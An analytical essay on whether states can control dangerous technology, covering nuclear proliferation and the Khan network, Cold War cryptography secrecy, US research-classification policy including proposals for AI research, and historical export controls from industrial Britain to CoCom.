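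Kemp thinks the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right, technical difficulty cannot explain why countries such as Italy and Sweden, which both developed centrifuges, never built a bomb. He says most states that could build one seem satisfied with knowing that they could, and value their ties to the United States and its allies more than a weapon they don't urgently need. They also face a strong norm against building one.

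These six cases show how far each explanation goes.

| Country | Access to fissile material | Did the government want a bomb? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Large stock of plutonium, own enrichment plant | Studied the option, decided against | No bomb |
| Sweden | Reactors and centrifuge research | For a time, until the 1960s | No bomb |
| Iraq | Little, from slow and outdated methods | Yes | No bomb before the 1991 war |
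| Libya | None of its own | On and off | Gave up its equipment in 2003 |
| Pakistan | Own centrifuges, after years of work | Yes | Tested in 1998 |
| North Korea | Own reactor, later centrifuges | Yes | First tested in 2006 |

Japan has the material and skill to build nuclear weapons but has not done so. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, about a fifth of it on Japanese soil, and the IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a bomb. Iraq's government badly wanted a weapon but failed to build one. Kemp attributes Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, to political and bureaucratic institutions that could not manage a research programme, and says that technology controls made those weaknesses worse. He would keep some controls for this reason, and also thinks they limit the spread of more powerful centrifuges and make other routes to fissile material harder to use.

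Kemp's conclusion has some problems. His count probably overstates how many states are close to a bomb, because a country that builds a working centrifuge has not yet run the large number that a bomb requires. A state's choice not to build a bomb is also partly a response to pressure. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France, and dropped the deal after the United States called its alliance with South Korea into question. American officials had time to apply that pressure because South Korea still needed a foreign supplier. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, praises Kemp's research but doubts that it will settle whether to control supply or influence demand, a question that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

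Still, politics explains more than supply controls do about the countries people most often have in mind when they ask this question. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that know the whole process of making fissile material but have not built weapons. Export controls don't stop Germany or Japan, but they matter for a much smaller group of states that want a bomb and cannot easily make what they need.

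### What A. Q. Khan's customers got

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, gave those states a way to buy what they could not make. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took centrifuge plans home to Pakistan and built a network of suppliers for its nuclear programme. He later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If states lack only drawings and equipment, his customers should have made quick progress.

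Montgomery's 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that purchases of centrifuge technology slowed the buyers down. Khan's plans were incomplete and contained errors, and Urenco had abandoned the design before he took it. The plans gave no reasons for the original engineers' choices of materials and dimensions. The machine was also difficult because its long rotor had flexible joints and had to spin faster than the speeds at which it begins to bend and shake. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge with a single short rotor that stayed below those speeds, but dropped it in favour of Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed the simple kind themselves.

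Khan's customers inherited the same problems. Khan said that Iran and Libya lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained people and technical knowledge. Iran knew its centrifuge design was poor but could not test its first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used the complete bomb-making system that Khan apparently promised.

The shared design also made the customers easier to catch, because they all needed the same parts and an unusual order could reveal a programme. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they followed a shipment of parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and stopped it. Montgomery says that knowledge of the equipment also helped to sabotage Iran's enrichment plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. He calls the overall effect of centrifuges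 spreading a success for nonproliferation.

That goes too far. The six-year and two-year figures are for different machines, and the one that took longer can enrich more uranium. Pakistan did get its bomb, and nobody knows whether sticking to the simple design would have been faster. Iran's first working centrifuge was a copy of the type Khan sold. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, most of the way to weapons grade. North Korea picked a better version of Khan's machine and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Its first bomb test used plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan did not speed that up, but his centrifuges have probably helped enlarge its arsenal since.

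Montgomery is more convincing about why buying does little for a weak programme. The states most eager to buy are often those least able to use what they get, and a state that depends on a supplier can lose it. North Korea, which learned to make the parts at home, gained the most. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks this had little effect on how quickly Pakistan built its own bomb, because its engineers still had to acquire the skills behind the design, but he doesn't estimate how long they would have needed without China's help.

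### Could AI replace the missing experts?

Unlike a stolen blueprint, a language model can answer follow-up questions. Allison and Herzog argue that models trained on scientific papers and technical manuals may guide less experienced people through work that used to require specialists. AI companies have a commercial reason to make their models good at mathematics, coding and science, though not to build a tool for designing weapons. Allison and Herzog expect some of that general ability to carry over to weapons design. They reject Montgomery's view that states will struggle to absorb AI as they struggled with centrifuges. Many people already use AI at work, so a government could draw on their experience, much as Ukraine's army drew on civilian drone racers.

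Allison and Herzog then model a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and those that help others detect it. They give each side a score. The score for hiding starts at 20 and follows the curve

P(t) = 120/(1 + 5e^(−*g*t))

where t is the number of years from 2025 and *g* sets the speed of growth. The score for detection, D(t), starts at 50 and rises in two steps to 59, or in three larger steps to 82 if governments invest heavily. States begin secret attempts at a rate of 0.05 a year. Detection is nearly certain while D is well ahead, but its probability falls to 10 percent once P is.

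| Scenario | Initial doubling time of P | Undetected attempts expected in ten years | With heavy investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 3 years | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

An expected number of 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33 percent chance of at least one. If a clear advantage for hiding also leads more states to try, the expected number for transformative AI rises to 1.44, which means a 76 percent chance.

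These results follow almost entirely from the assumed curves. The expected number of undetected attempts is roughly 0.05 × 0.9 times the number of years P is above D. In the transformative case, P passes 50 after about 1.1 years, which leaves 8.9 years, and 0.045 × 8.9 is 0.40. Heavy investment barely helps in that case because Allison and Herzog assume that P rises to 120 while D stops at 82. One of their checks also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

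Only a small part of the model is based on observation. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes that have come to light since the start of 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of the four had begun before that year. This count supports the rate of 0.05 a year reasonably well, but none of the programmes used a language model. The doubling time of seven months comes from measurements of AI capabilities, and nobody has measured whether those capabilities make an enrichment plant easier to build or hide. Allison and Herzog say that the model is a way of structuring the problem and should not be used for prediction.

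Montgomery expects AI to help both states seeking nuclear weapons and those trying to stop them. A model might speed up the design of centrifuge parts and help analysts find the factory that makes them. If Kemp is right that most states could already build a basic centrifuge before these models existed, AI removes little of what was stopping them. It might matter more in a country like Libya, where it could help inexperienced engineers work out why a rotor keeps failing. The engineers would still have to build and break many rotors, under a government that had trouble running a research programme at all.

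## Can a state control basic science?

There is a good case for controlling the science first, even though governments have guarded fissile material more successfully than the physics of the bomb. Every later stage depends on the science. If only one country had known that uranium nuclei split, no rival would have looked for a bomb design or bought centrifuges, and most of the later controls would have been unnecessary. A discovery is also easiest to guard while it is new, when the few people who know it may all work in the same building. Finally, publication cannot be undone, so withholding a result at first leaves a government free to release it later.

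Early control works only if officials recognise an important discovery and foreign scientists fail to make it themselves. Cryptography, the science of codes, is a better test than fission of how long foreigners take to repeat a discovery, because Hahn and Strassmann had published their fission results before anyone tried to keep the subject secret. In cryptography, government and company researchers made several discoveries in secret that outsiders later made in the open, and both sets of dates are known.

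### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, almost everyone assumed that two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, so armies had to deliver huge quantities of keys. Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he too thought this was obvious and had no reason to look for an alternative. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared secret. One night in bed Ellis asked himself whether written messages could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had proved that in principle they could.

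Ellis wrote this up in a secret report in January 1970 but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. It was essentially what is now called RSA, which is secure because it is very hard to work out two large prime numbers from their product. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, then found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. They publicly choose a base *x* and a number *q*. One picks a secret number *a*, the other picks a secret number *b*, and they send each other the remainders when *xᵃ* and *xᵇ* are divided by *q*. Each then raises the number he received to his own secret power and divides by *q* again. Both get the same remainder, that of *xᵃᵇ*, which is their key.

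With *x* = 3, *q* = 17 and secret numbers 6 and 7, they send each other 15 and 11, and both end up with 8. An eavesdropper has to work out which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17. This is easy with such a small *q*, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on ordinary computers when *q* has many hundreds of digits.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in June 1976 and the key exchange in November. Ellis says Williamson took so long to write up his version that his internal report was only three months old by then. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described RSA in April 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997.

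The other secret was a way of breaking codes. Around 1974 an IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted for civilian use. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, reveals that the team, to which he belonged, already knew the technique now called differential cryptanalysis. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables. An attacker who does not know the key cannot follow one message through this process, so he encrypts two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a way he has chosen. DES mixes in the key *k* with an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. When the attacker compares the two results, the key cancels out:

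(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

He therefore knows the difference that enters a table without knowing the key. The tables are slightly uneven, so for one particular input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs produce the same output difference. If he guesses that output difference, he is right a quarter of the time. He can string such guesses together over many rounds to predict a difference in the final coded messages, and when it appears he learns something about the key. IBM chose the tables so that no guess would succeed more than a quarter of the time and every string of guesses would involve many tables. With *n* tables, the chance of guessing them all correctly is at most about (1/4)ⁿ. When outsiders finally worked out the attack, it needed roughly 160 trillion chosen messages to break DES.

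IBM published the whole DES algorithm but not the reasons for its tables. Coppersmith says IBM decided this after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ. The technique worked against many other codes, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it had been revealed. Sean Murphy, a British mathematician, published the technique in 1990, shortly before Shamir and his student Eli Biham, who had been working on it since 1988.

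| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Life of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Key exchange | 1974 | November 1976 | 2–3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | About 16 years |

### Why one secret lasted longer

At first, few outsiders were doing research that could uncover either secret. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that cryptography barely existed as an academic subject in the early 1970s, with no professors teaching it and no conferences on it. When the government asked the public for an encryption algorithm, IBM submitted the only serious one.

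The methods of Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group, which came to be called public-key encryption, solved a problem that people outside the intelligence agencies had begun to notice. Hellman could see that businesses would soon be sending confidential data between computers, often to people with whom they had never exchanged a key. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had thought of his own solution in 1974. Codebreaking, by contrast, was mostly done by intelligence agencies, and few academics worked on it until DES gave them a public cipher to attack.

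Although academics were suspicious of the DES tables from the start, they spent more than a decade trying to break the code before they found the technique that IBM had guarded against. IBM's precautions may have delayed them, since early experiments with the method on DES would have looked unpromising. The method worked much better on FEAL, a weaker Japanese code, and the first open publications to use parts of it, from 1988, were attacks on FEAL.

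Some of the difference may also be luck. Suppose outsiders were equally likely to make either discovery, at a constant rate that gave each secret an average life of eight years. Each secret would still have a 35 percent chance of being discovered within 3.4 years and a 14 percent chance of lasting at least 16 years. The table is also biased towards short lives because it leaves out any discoveries the agencies are still hiding.

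As more people entered the field, secrets seem to have become harder to keep. Schneier reports that in 1999 academics found a weakness in another NSA algorithm, one the agency said it had discovered only four years earlier. By then, researchers from 10 countries had submitted 15 entries in response to a government call for a successor to DES. Schneier concludes from DES that the NSA was two decades ahead in the 1970s, but his evidence comes from one technique, which is not enough to judge the whole field. In public-key encryption, researchers working in secret were ahead by a few years at most.

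GCHQ may have gained little from its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that its researchers found the mathematics without seeing what it was for. The military had less need to communicate securely with strangers, because soldiers mostly talk to people in their own chain of command, who can be given keys in advance. He says the first military device to use public-key encryption appeared only in the 1980s, well after the academic papers. Ellis deliberately says nothing about applications, so there may have been earlier ones. Differential cryptanalysis was probably the more valuable secret, because it helped with attacking foreign codes as well as designing American ones. But to protect it, IBM stayed silent about the tables, which convinced many people that DES contained a hidden weakness.

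### The NSA and the universities

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing from his home address, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that articles on encryption might break the law on arms exports. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the NSA's director cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but warned Hellman that the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if a court disagreed (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers for them, because the university would have found it easier to defend a professor than a student (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). The government did nothing. By then some 7,000 people had written to MIT to request a report on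 the RSA encryption method.

The Patent Office tried a more direct method, ordering inventors to keep their work secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government do this to any patent applicant, even if no public money paid for the invention. In 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device and faced two years in prison if he disobeyed it. Three engineers in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government withdrew them within months.

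The NSA had already missed its best chance to act early when it reviewed and approved the application for the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the wording was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat". Rivest could not have described RSA in his application because he had not invented it yet, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop an idea at its source.

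Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research. The NSA history calls his bill "dead on arrival", because both Congress and President Carter wanted fewer such controls. He settled for a voluntary system that a group of academics had helped to design. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, but nobody had to make them. Davida, the only member of the group to oppose the plan, argued that it was too hard to tell basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems.

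Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems in two, which it resolved with their authors. This may mean there was little to worry about, or that authors with more sensitive results did not submit them. The agency feared that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The system collapsed after about a decade, which Inman attributed to the rapid growth in uses for cryptography.

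Wallerstein doubted that it would work in other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency understood the work and had a direct use for it. A similar office for AI would have a much larger workload, since NeurIPS, only one of the field's large conferences, accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025.

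Inman later said that publication had done less harm than he feared, because foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new methods. He also said that, given the choice again, he would want American companies to get strong encryption sooner, to protect their designs from theft. This is one man's recollection, and the records that could confirm it are presumably still secret. But a contractor's report for the NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, had similarly warned in 1981 that poorly protected civilian systems might become a threat to national security.

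### The Corson report

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building better weapons with Western technology, and some wanted to restrict what universities could publish. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), known as the Corson report after the panel's chair, Dale Corson, examined how the technology was getting out. The panel found serious losses through equipment sales, spying and illegal trade, but it was shown no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly damaged national security. There may still have been some, because it is hard to trace a weapon back to a journal article. The panel accepted that published American research had strengthened Soviet science in general.

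The panel was more worried about know-how. Published basic science rarely has a direct military use, it argued, whereas the detailed recipe for making a microchip does, and a visitor learns it by working in a laboratory for months. It therefore recommended leaving university research completely open unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
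- It has identifiable direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly countries that also have it control it equally well.

If research met all four criteria, the government could classify it or, in a small "gray area", attach conditions to its funding. Under those conditions, the government could exclude citizens of certain countries from a project and ask to see manuscripts 60 days before publication, but the university would still decide what to publish.

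The condition that rivals have no other source is the hardest to meet and to check. The neutron measurements of 1939 would not have met it, since a group in Paris had the same result. Public-key encryption might have met it in 1976, when the only other known discoverers were British and had not disclosed their work. But the NSA could not have known what Soviet mathematicians had found.

The National Academies panel preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better research, to security by secrecy. It cited the transistor, which American companies had shared freely in the early 1950s and which had given the United States a great lead in electronics. Openness worked better against the country's military rival than against its commercial ones. The Soviet Union had access to much of the same published science and never caught up in computing, but Sony and other Japanese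 firms also built on the transistor, and by the 1980s they were beating American companies in consumer electronics.

### NSDD-189 and the pressure on it

President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003), written for Congress after the attacks of 2001 had revived the argument, describes this as federal policy. The definition excludes proprietary research, which companies keep to themselves.

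The directive is still in force. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, an article for university lawyers, explains that export rules follow the same principle and do not require a licence if researchers intend to publish and accept no restrictions. Without this exemption, an American professor might need a licence to explain a technique to a Chinese student, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The article warns that recent measures against Chinese access to research could lead the government to narrow the exemption.

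So far, those measures have mostly restricted funding and partnerships. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 bars research funding to certain companies linked to the Chinese military and expands spot checks on grants (Edwards, *Emil Michael Announces Key Actions to Safeguard DOW-Funded Research*, 2026). Congress has also forbidden the Pentagon to fund fundamental research that universities do with institutions on a special list, unless an official grants a waiver. *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (Mondaq, 2026) puts the list at 130 institutions, most of them Chinese, and notes that the Pentagon added prominent civilian universities in July 2026. In August the Pentagon ordered audits of foreign partnerships at 30 American universities, and by October it said that all 30 had cut ties with institutions of concern (Newsroom America, 2026).

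Under these restrictions, a scientist at a listed university can still read the published paper but loses time in the laboratory, which the Corson panel also thought worth restricting in a few cases. The panel first considered the subject of the research, however, while the new funding ban depends on who the partner is. The ban can therefore block joint work on a subject with no military use, and the United States then loses access to the foreign partner's knowledge.

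The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) lists technology theft among the threats to American research, but says that protection must not unduly slow innovation. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that the strategy also aims to attract the best foreign researchers, whereas the previous year's security strategy said that global talent undercut American workers.

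A government can also refuse to fund a line of research. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a July 2026 ban on US federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could make a virus or other biological agent more harmful. The ban may prevent American laboratories from making dangerous discoveries that could leak, but it does not stop a foreign government from funding the same experiments.

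### What secrecy costs at home

The Corson panel based its claim that secrecy slows a country's own research mainly on reasoning about how science works. The economist Daniel Gross tested the claim on wartime patents in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, many of them in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government cancelled nearly all the orders at the end of the war, so Gross could follow what happened to the inventions once they became public.

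He found that the orders helped keep the inventions out of public view. But other inventors built on them less and later than on comparable inventions without orders, and the owners had more trouble turning them into products. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the inventions with the most military value, and some of those may have had fewer peacetime uses. Still, the orders lasted only a few years and covered particular inventions. Secrecy about a basic result would probably do more harm, since researchers in many fields might have used it.

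A wartime government may reasonably accept slower research at home for a few years. This is harder to justify if the rival is likely to make the discovery soon anyway, because the restrictions then delay the rival very little.

### Could AI research be "born secret"?

Some researchers who worry about dangerous AI want the government to be able to classify discoveries that make models more capable. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether American law would allow this, using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Under a similar law for AI, a new training method could be secret from the moment a researcher thought of it, even in a private laboratory. The aim is partly to keep such methods from rival states, but also to keep them from terrorists and to prevent companies from building systems nobody can control.

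The government does not have this power now. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters. The president's general rules on classification apply to information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they exclude basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. Officials could classify AI research the government funds, and could put a secrecy order on a patent application. Mark and Scher conclude that officials would need a new law from Congress to control private research more broadly.

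That law would then have to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. An order that forbids someone to publish is a prior restraint, and American courts presume it to be unconstitutional. The government has to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think a classification scheme might depend on persuading a court that AI escaping human control would be such a harm. An order that aimed only to preserve a lead over China would be even harder to defend. A paper that shows how to make training 10 percent cheaper may help a rival, but the harm is neither immediate nor easy to trace to the paper.

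The precedents are weak on both sides. In 1979 a judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. A district court held that the program's source code was protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect AI algorithms, but probably not model weights, which instruct a computer rather than communicate ideas to people.

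Even a valid law would be hard to apply to AI research. The Atomic Energy Act can define what it covers in terms of weapons and fissile material. But an improvement in how an AI model learns may be equally useful for translating novels, designing drugs and attacking computer networks, so a definition broad enough to cover the dangerous findings would cover much of the field.

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a private AI laboratory can restrict what its researchers publish in ways the government may not. It can make them sign confidentiality agreements and decide which results to publish.

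## Do controls on know-how and equipment work better than controls on products?

A state that cannot stop a science from spreading abroad can still try to stop the workers and machines that turn it into goods from leaving. Britain tried this for more than a century and largely failed. Later controls on know-how worked somewhat better, mainly because industry had come to depend on more know-how than one emigrant could remember.

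### Britain's artisans and machines

In 1695 Parliament banned the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine, and in 1718 it criminalized enticing metalworkers, wool workers and watchmakers abroad. Laws of the 1770s and 1780s extended the export ban to machines and tools for the cotton, iron and steel trades. The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, carried a warning that the ban included parts, models and plans.

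English workers went abroad anyway. John Holker, a textile maker from near Manchester, spent decades recruiting them and collecting tools for the French government, according to *On Early Technology Transfer*, by the European industrial heritage network ERIH. The BBC's *Industrial espionage* tells the story of Samuel Slater, who worked in a Derbyshire cotton mill. In 1787 he read in a Philadelphia newspaper about a £100 reward for a machine designer. He sailed two years later without drawings, and by the end of 1790 he had Richard Arkwright's spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

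*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found that the bans became more contradictory and harder for the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, to enforce. In a letter it cites, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck describes how customs officers in Boston asked whether he had sworn a false oath to get out of England with his tools, and laughed when he answered with a line of satirical verse about oaths. Smugglers also loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against being caught, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article.

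The ban on exporting machines also gave their makers a reason to emigrate. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, a member of Parliament complained that British machine-makers could not legally fill orders worth £20,000, while skilled men went abroad to build the same machines. William Cockerill of Lancashire had done this in 1799. He settled in what is now Belgium, and his family's factories later supplied much of the continent. The mathematician Charles Babbage objected in *On the Exportation of Machinery* in 1832 that the law sacrificed the people who made machines to the people who used them.

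The British Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824. From 1825 the Board of Trade could license exports of machinery, and it often allowed machine tools while refusing spinning machines. Foreign buyers could therefore import lathes and use them to build spinning machines themselves. Parliament repealed the remaining ban in 1843.

It is hard to say how long the laws delayed the Americans. Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, so they were about 21 years behind, but those years include the War of Independence, and the country was short of capital. Jeremy's 1981 book, *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution*, treats the laws as one obstacle among several, along with the lack of technical publications and workers' resistance to new methods. In a later paper, *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, he finds that the technology spread between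 Britain, France and America mostly through migrant artisans, and he calls secretiveness the greatest barrier to that spread. Secrecy was an old habit among manufacturers, who could control what visitors saw more easily than customs officers could control who boarded a ship.

### The Bucy report

By the 1970s, nobody could have rebuilt a jet engine factory from memory as Slater had rebuilt a cotton mill. A task force of the US Defense Science Board had found in 1970 that secrecy was most useful close to production. The board then set up another task force, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, to decide what the country should stop selling to Communist states. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report. Separate groups studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all four concluded that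 design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than research or finished goods.

A country that buys a factory with instructors learns to make a whole range of products and then to improve them. If it buys a computer instead, it gets the use of that one machine, and whatever it can learn from it is already some years old. The seller can stop supplying computers but cannot take back skills it has taught. The groups ranked 17 ways of passing on technology, and the ones near the top all involve a seller who actively teaches.

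| Effect | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Complete factories ready to run, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures |
| Medium in most industries | Engineering documents, consulting, licences with some know-how |
| Low | Products without maintenance data, sales literature, trade exhibits |

The task force also wanted to control "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line. A rival that can buy nine of the ten machines it needs on the open market still can't make the product without the tenth. Current controls on chipmaking machines rest on the same idea. The task force thought finished products needed a licence only if they were militarily useful in themselves, because taking them apart was "rarely" an effective way to discover how to make them.

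The report gave little weight to a buyer's promise to use equipment only for civilian purposes. The Soviet Union soon put American equipment to military use. The army that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 used trucks from a huge factory on the Kama River that American companies had helped to equip.

Much of this rests on the judgement of experienced people rather than a study of cases, and the Bucy report calls its own ranking arbitrary. Many members came from companies that would have liked to sell more finished goods with less paperwork. But the proposals would have cost those companies some profitable business, since the report found that firms in three of the four industries had repeatedly sold know-how that their competitors guarded.

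The task force also wanted the government to use its limited staff better. The export office received more than 200 licence applications a day. Only 20 to 25 concerned Communist countries, and the office dealt with about a third of those within three weeks. It gave a routine sale as much attention as a contract to train foreign engineers. The task force proposed a much shorter list of controlled products, so that officials could examine the few dangerous contracts properly.

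### CoCom

The list it most wanted to shorten belonged to CoCom, the committee through which the United States, Japan and most of NATO agreed from 1950 to 1994 on what to withhold from Communist countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the rules under its own law. In some member countries that law covered goods but not technical data, so those governments could block the export of a machine but not of the instructions for building it.

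Congress adopted Bucy's approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which told the Pentagon to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. Bucy had wanted a short list, but it grew to hundreds of pages. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that the Reagan administration was proposing to expand it further, and that the Soviet Union had acquired complete industrial processes and equipment for microelectronics. CoCom continued to control mostly products. Products are easier to control than know-how because a customs officer can check a crate against a list but can't use one to judge what an engineer will explain on a visit.

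In 1987 a National Academies committee estimated that the West was five to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in technology. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the committee also cited Pentagon estimates that, without the controls, the Soviet military would have saved $500 million to $1 billion a year and the United States would have had to spend another $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times the first, so the Pentagon seems to have multiplied one guess by a fixed factor. The West's lead does not show that the controls worked either, because Soviet industry was also bad at using the technology it did obtain.

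### Toshiba and Kongsberg

A sale of milling machines in the early 1980s shows how much one piece of essential equipment can matter. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, had helped the Soviet Union find out how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. The Soviet Union still could not make them, because its computer-controlled milling machines were not accurate enough (Gilli and Gilli, 2019, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*).

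From 1982 to 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, delivered eight suitable machines to a Leningrad shipyard. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the largest ones. The export papers falsely described the machines as simpler models that CoCom allowed. Western technicians set up the machines and provided programs for them, which gave the shipyard skill it could not have developed quickly by itself. CoCom learned of the sale only at the end of 1985, from an employee of the trading company that had arranged it. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, but the shipyard already had the machines.

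The machines cannot account for all of the reduction in Soviet submarine noise that American officials blamed on the sale. Quieter submarines had begun to enter service in the late 1970s, and Norwegian investigators found that other Western European companies had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment before Toshiba did. The case still supports Bucy's advice on what to control, but it also shows a weakness in that advice. A shipyard needs only a few such machines and can use them for decades, so one dishonest exporter can undo years of careful licensing.

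### Copying a bomber and an engine

The Soviet Union's two best-known copies of Western aircraft technology began with finished products, which seems to contradict Bucy's view that taking products apart rarely works.

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart, used another for flight tests and kept the third for reference. Its engineers measured and drew about 105,000 parts. American aluminium sheet was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the engineers had to recalculate thicknesses throughout the aircraft. The copy, the Tu-4, flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built nearly 850.

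The Soviet Union took 23 months to copy the B-29. Boeing had taken about 25 months to get from an order for prototypes to the first flight, so copying saved almost no time compared with the original development. It probably saved a good deal compared with designing such a bomber alone, because the Soviet Union had built nothing like the B-29 before. The country was also well prepared to copy this bomber, because it already made engines descended from American designs it had licensed in the 1930s, and it used one of these instead of copying the B-29's.

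The copied jet engine was newer and simpler. In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union a few dozen Nene and Derwent engines, on the understanding that they were not for military use. Air entered the Nene through a single large spinning wheel, which was much easier to make than the many rows of small blades in other jet engines. The turbine was harder to make, because its blades had to stay strong at very high temperatures and Soviet metallurgists had to find a suitable alloy themselves. A MiG-15 prototype flew with a Nene in December 1947. Soviet factories then copied the engine and later made a more powerful version. American pilots met the MiG-15 over Korea in November 1950.

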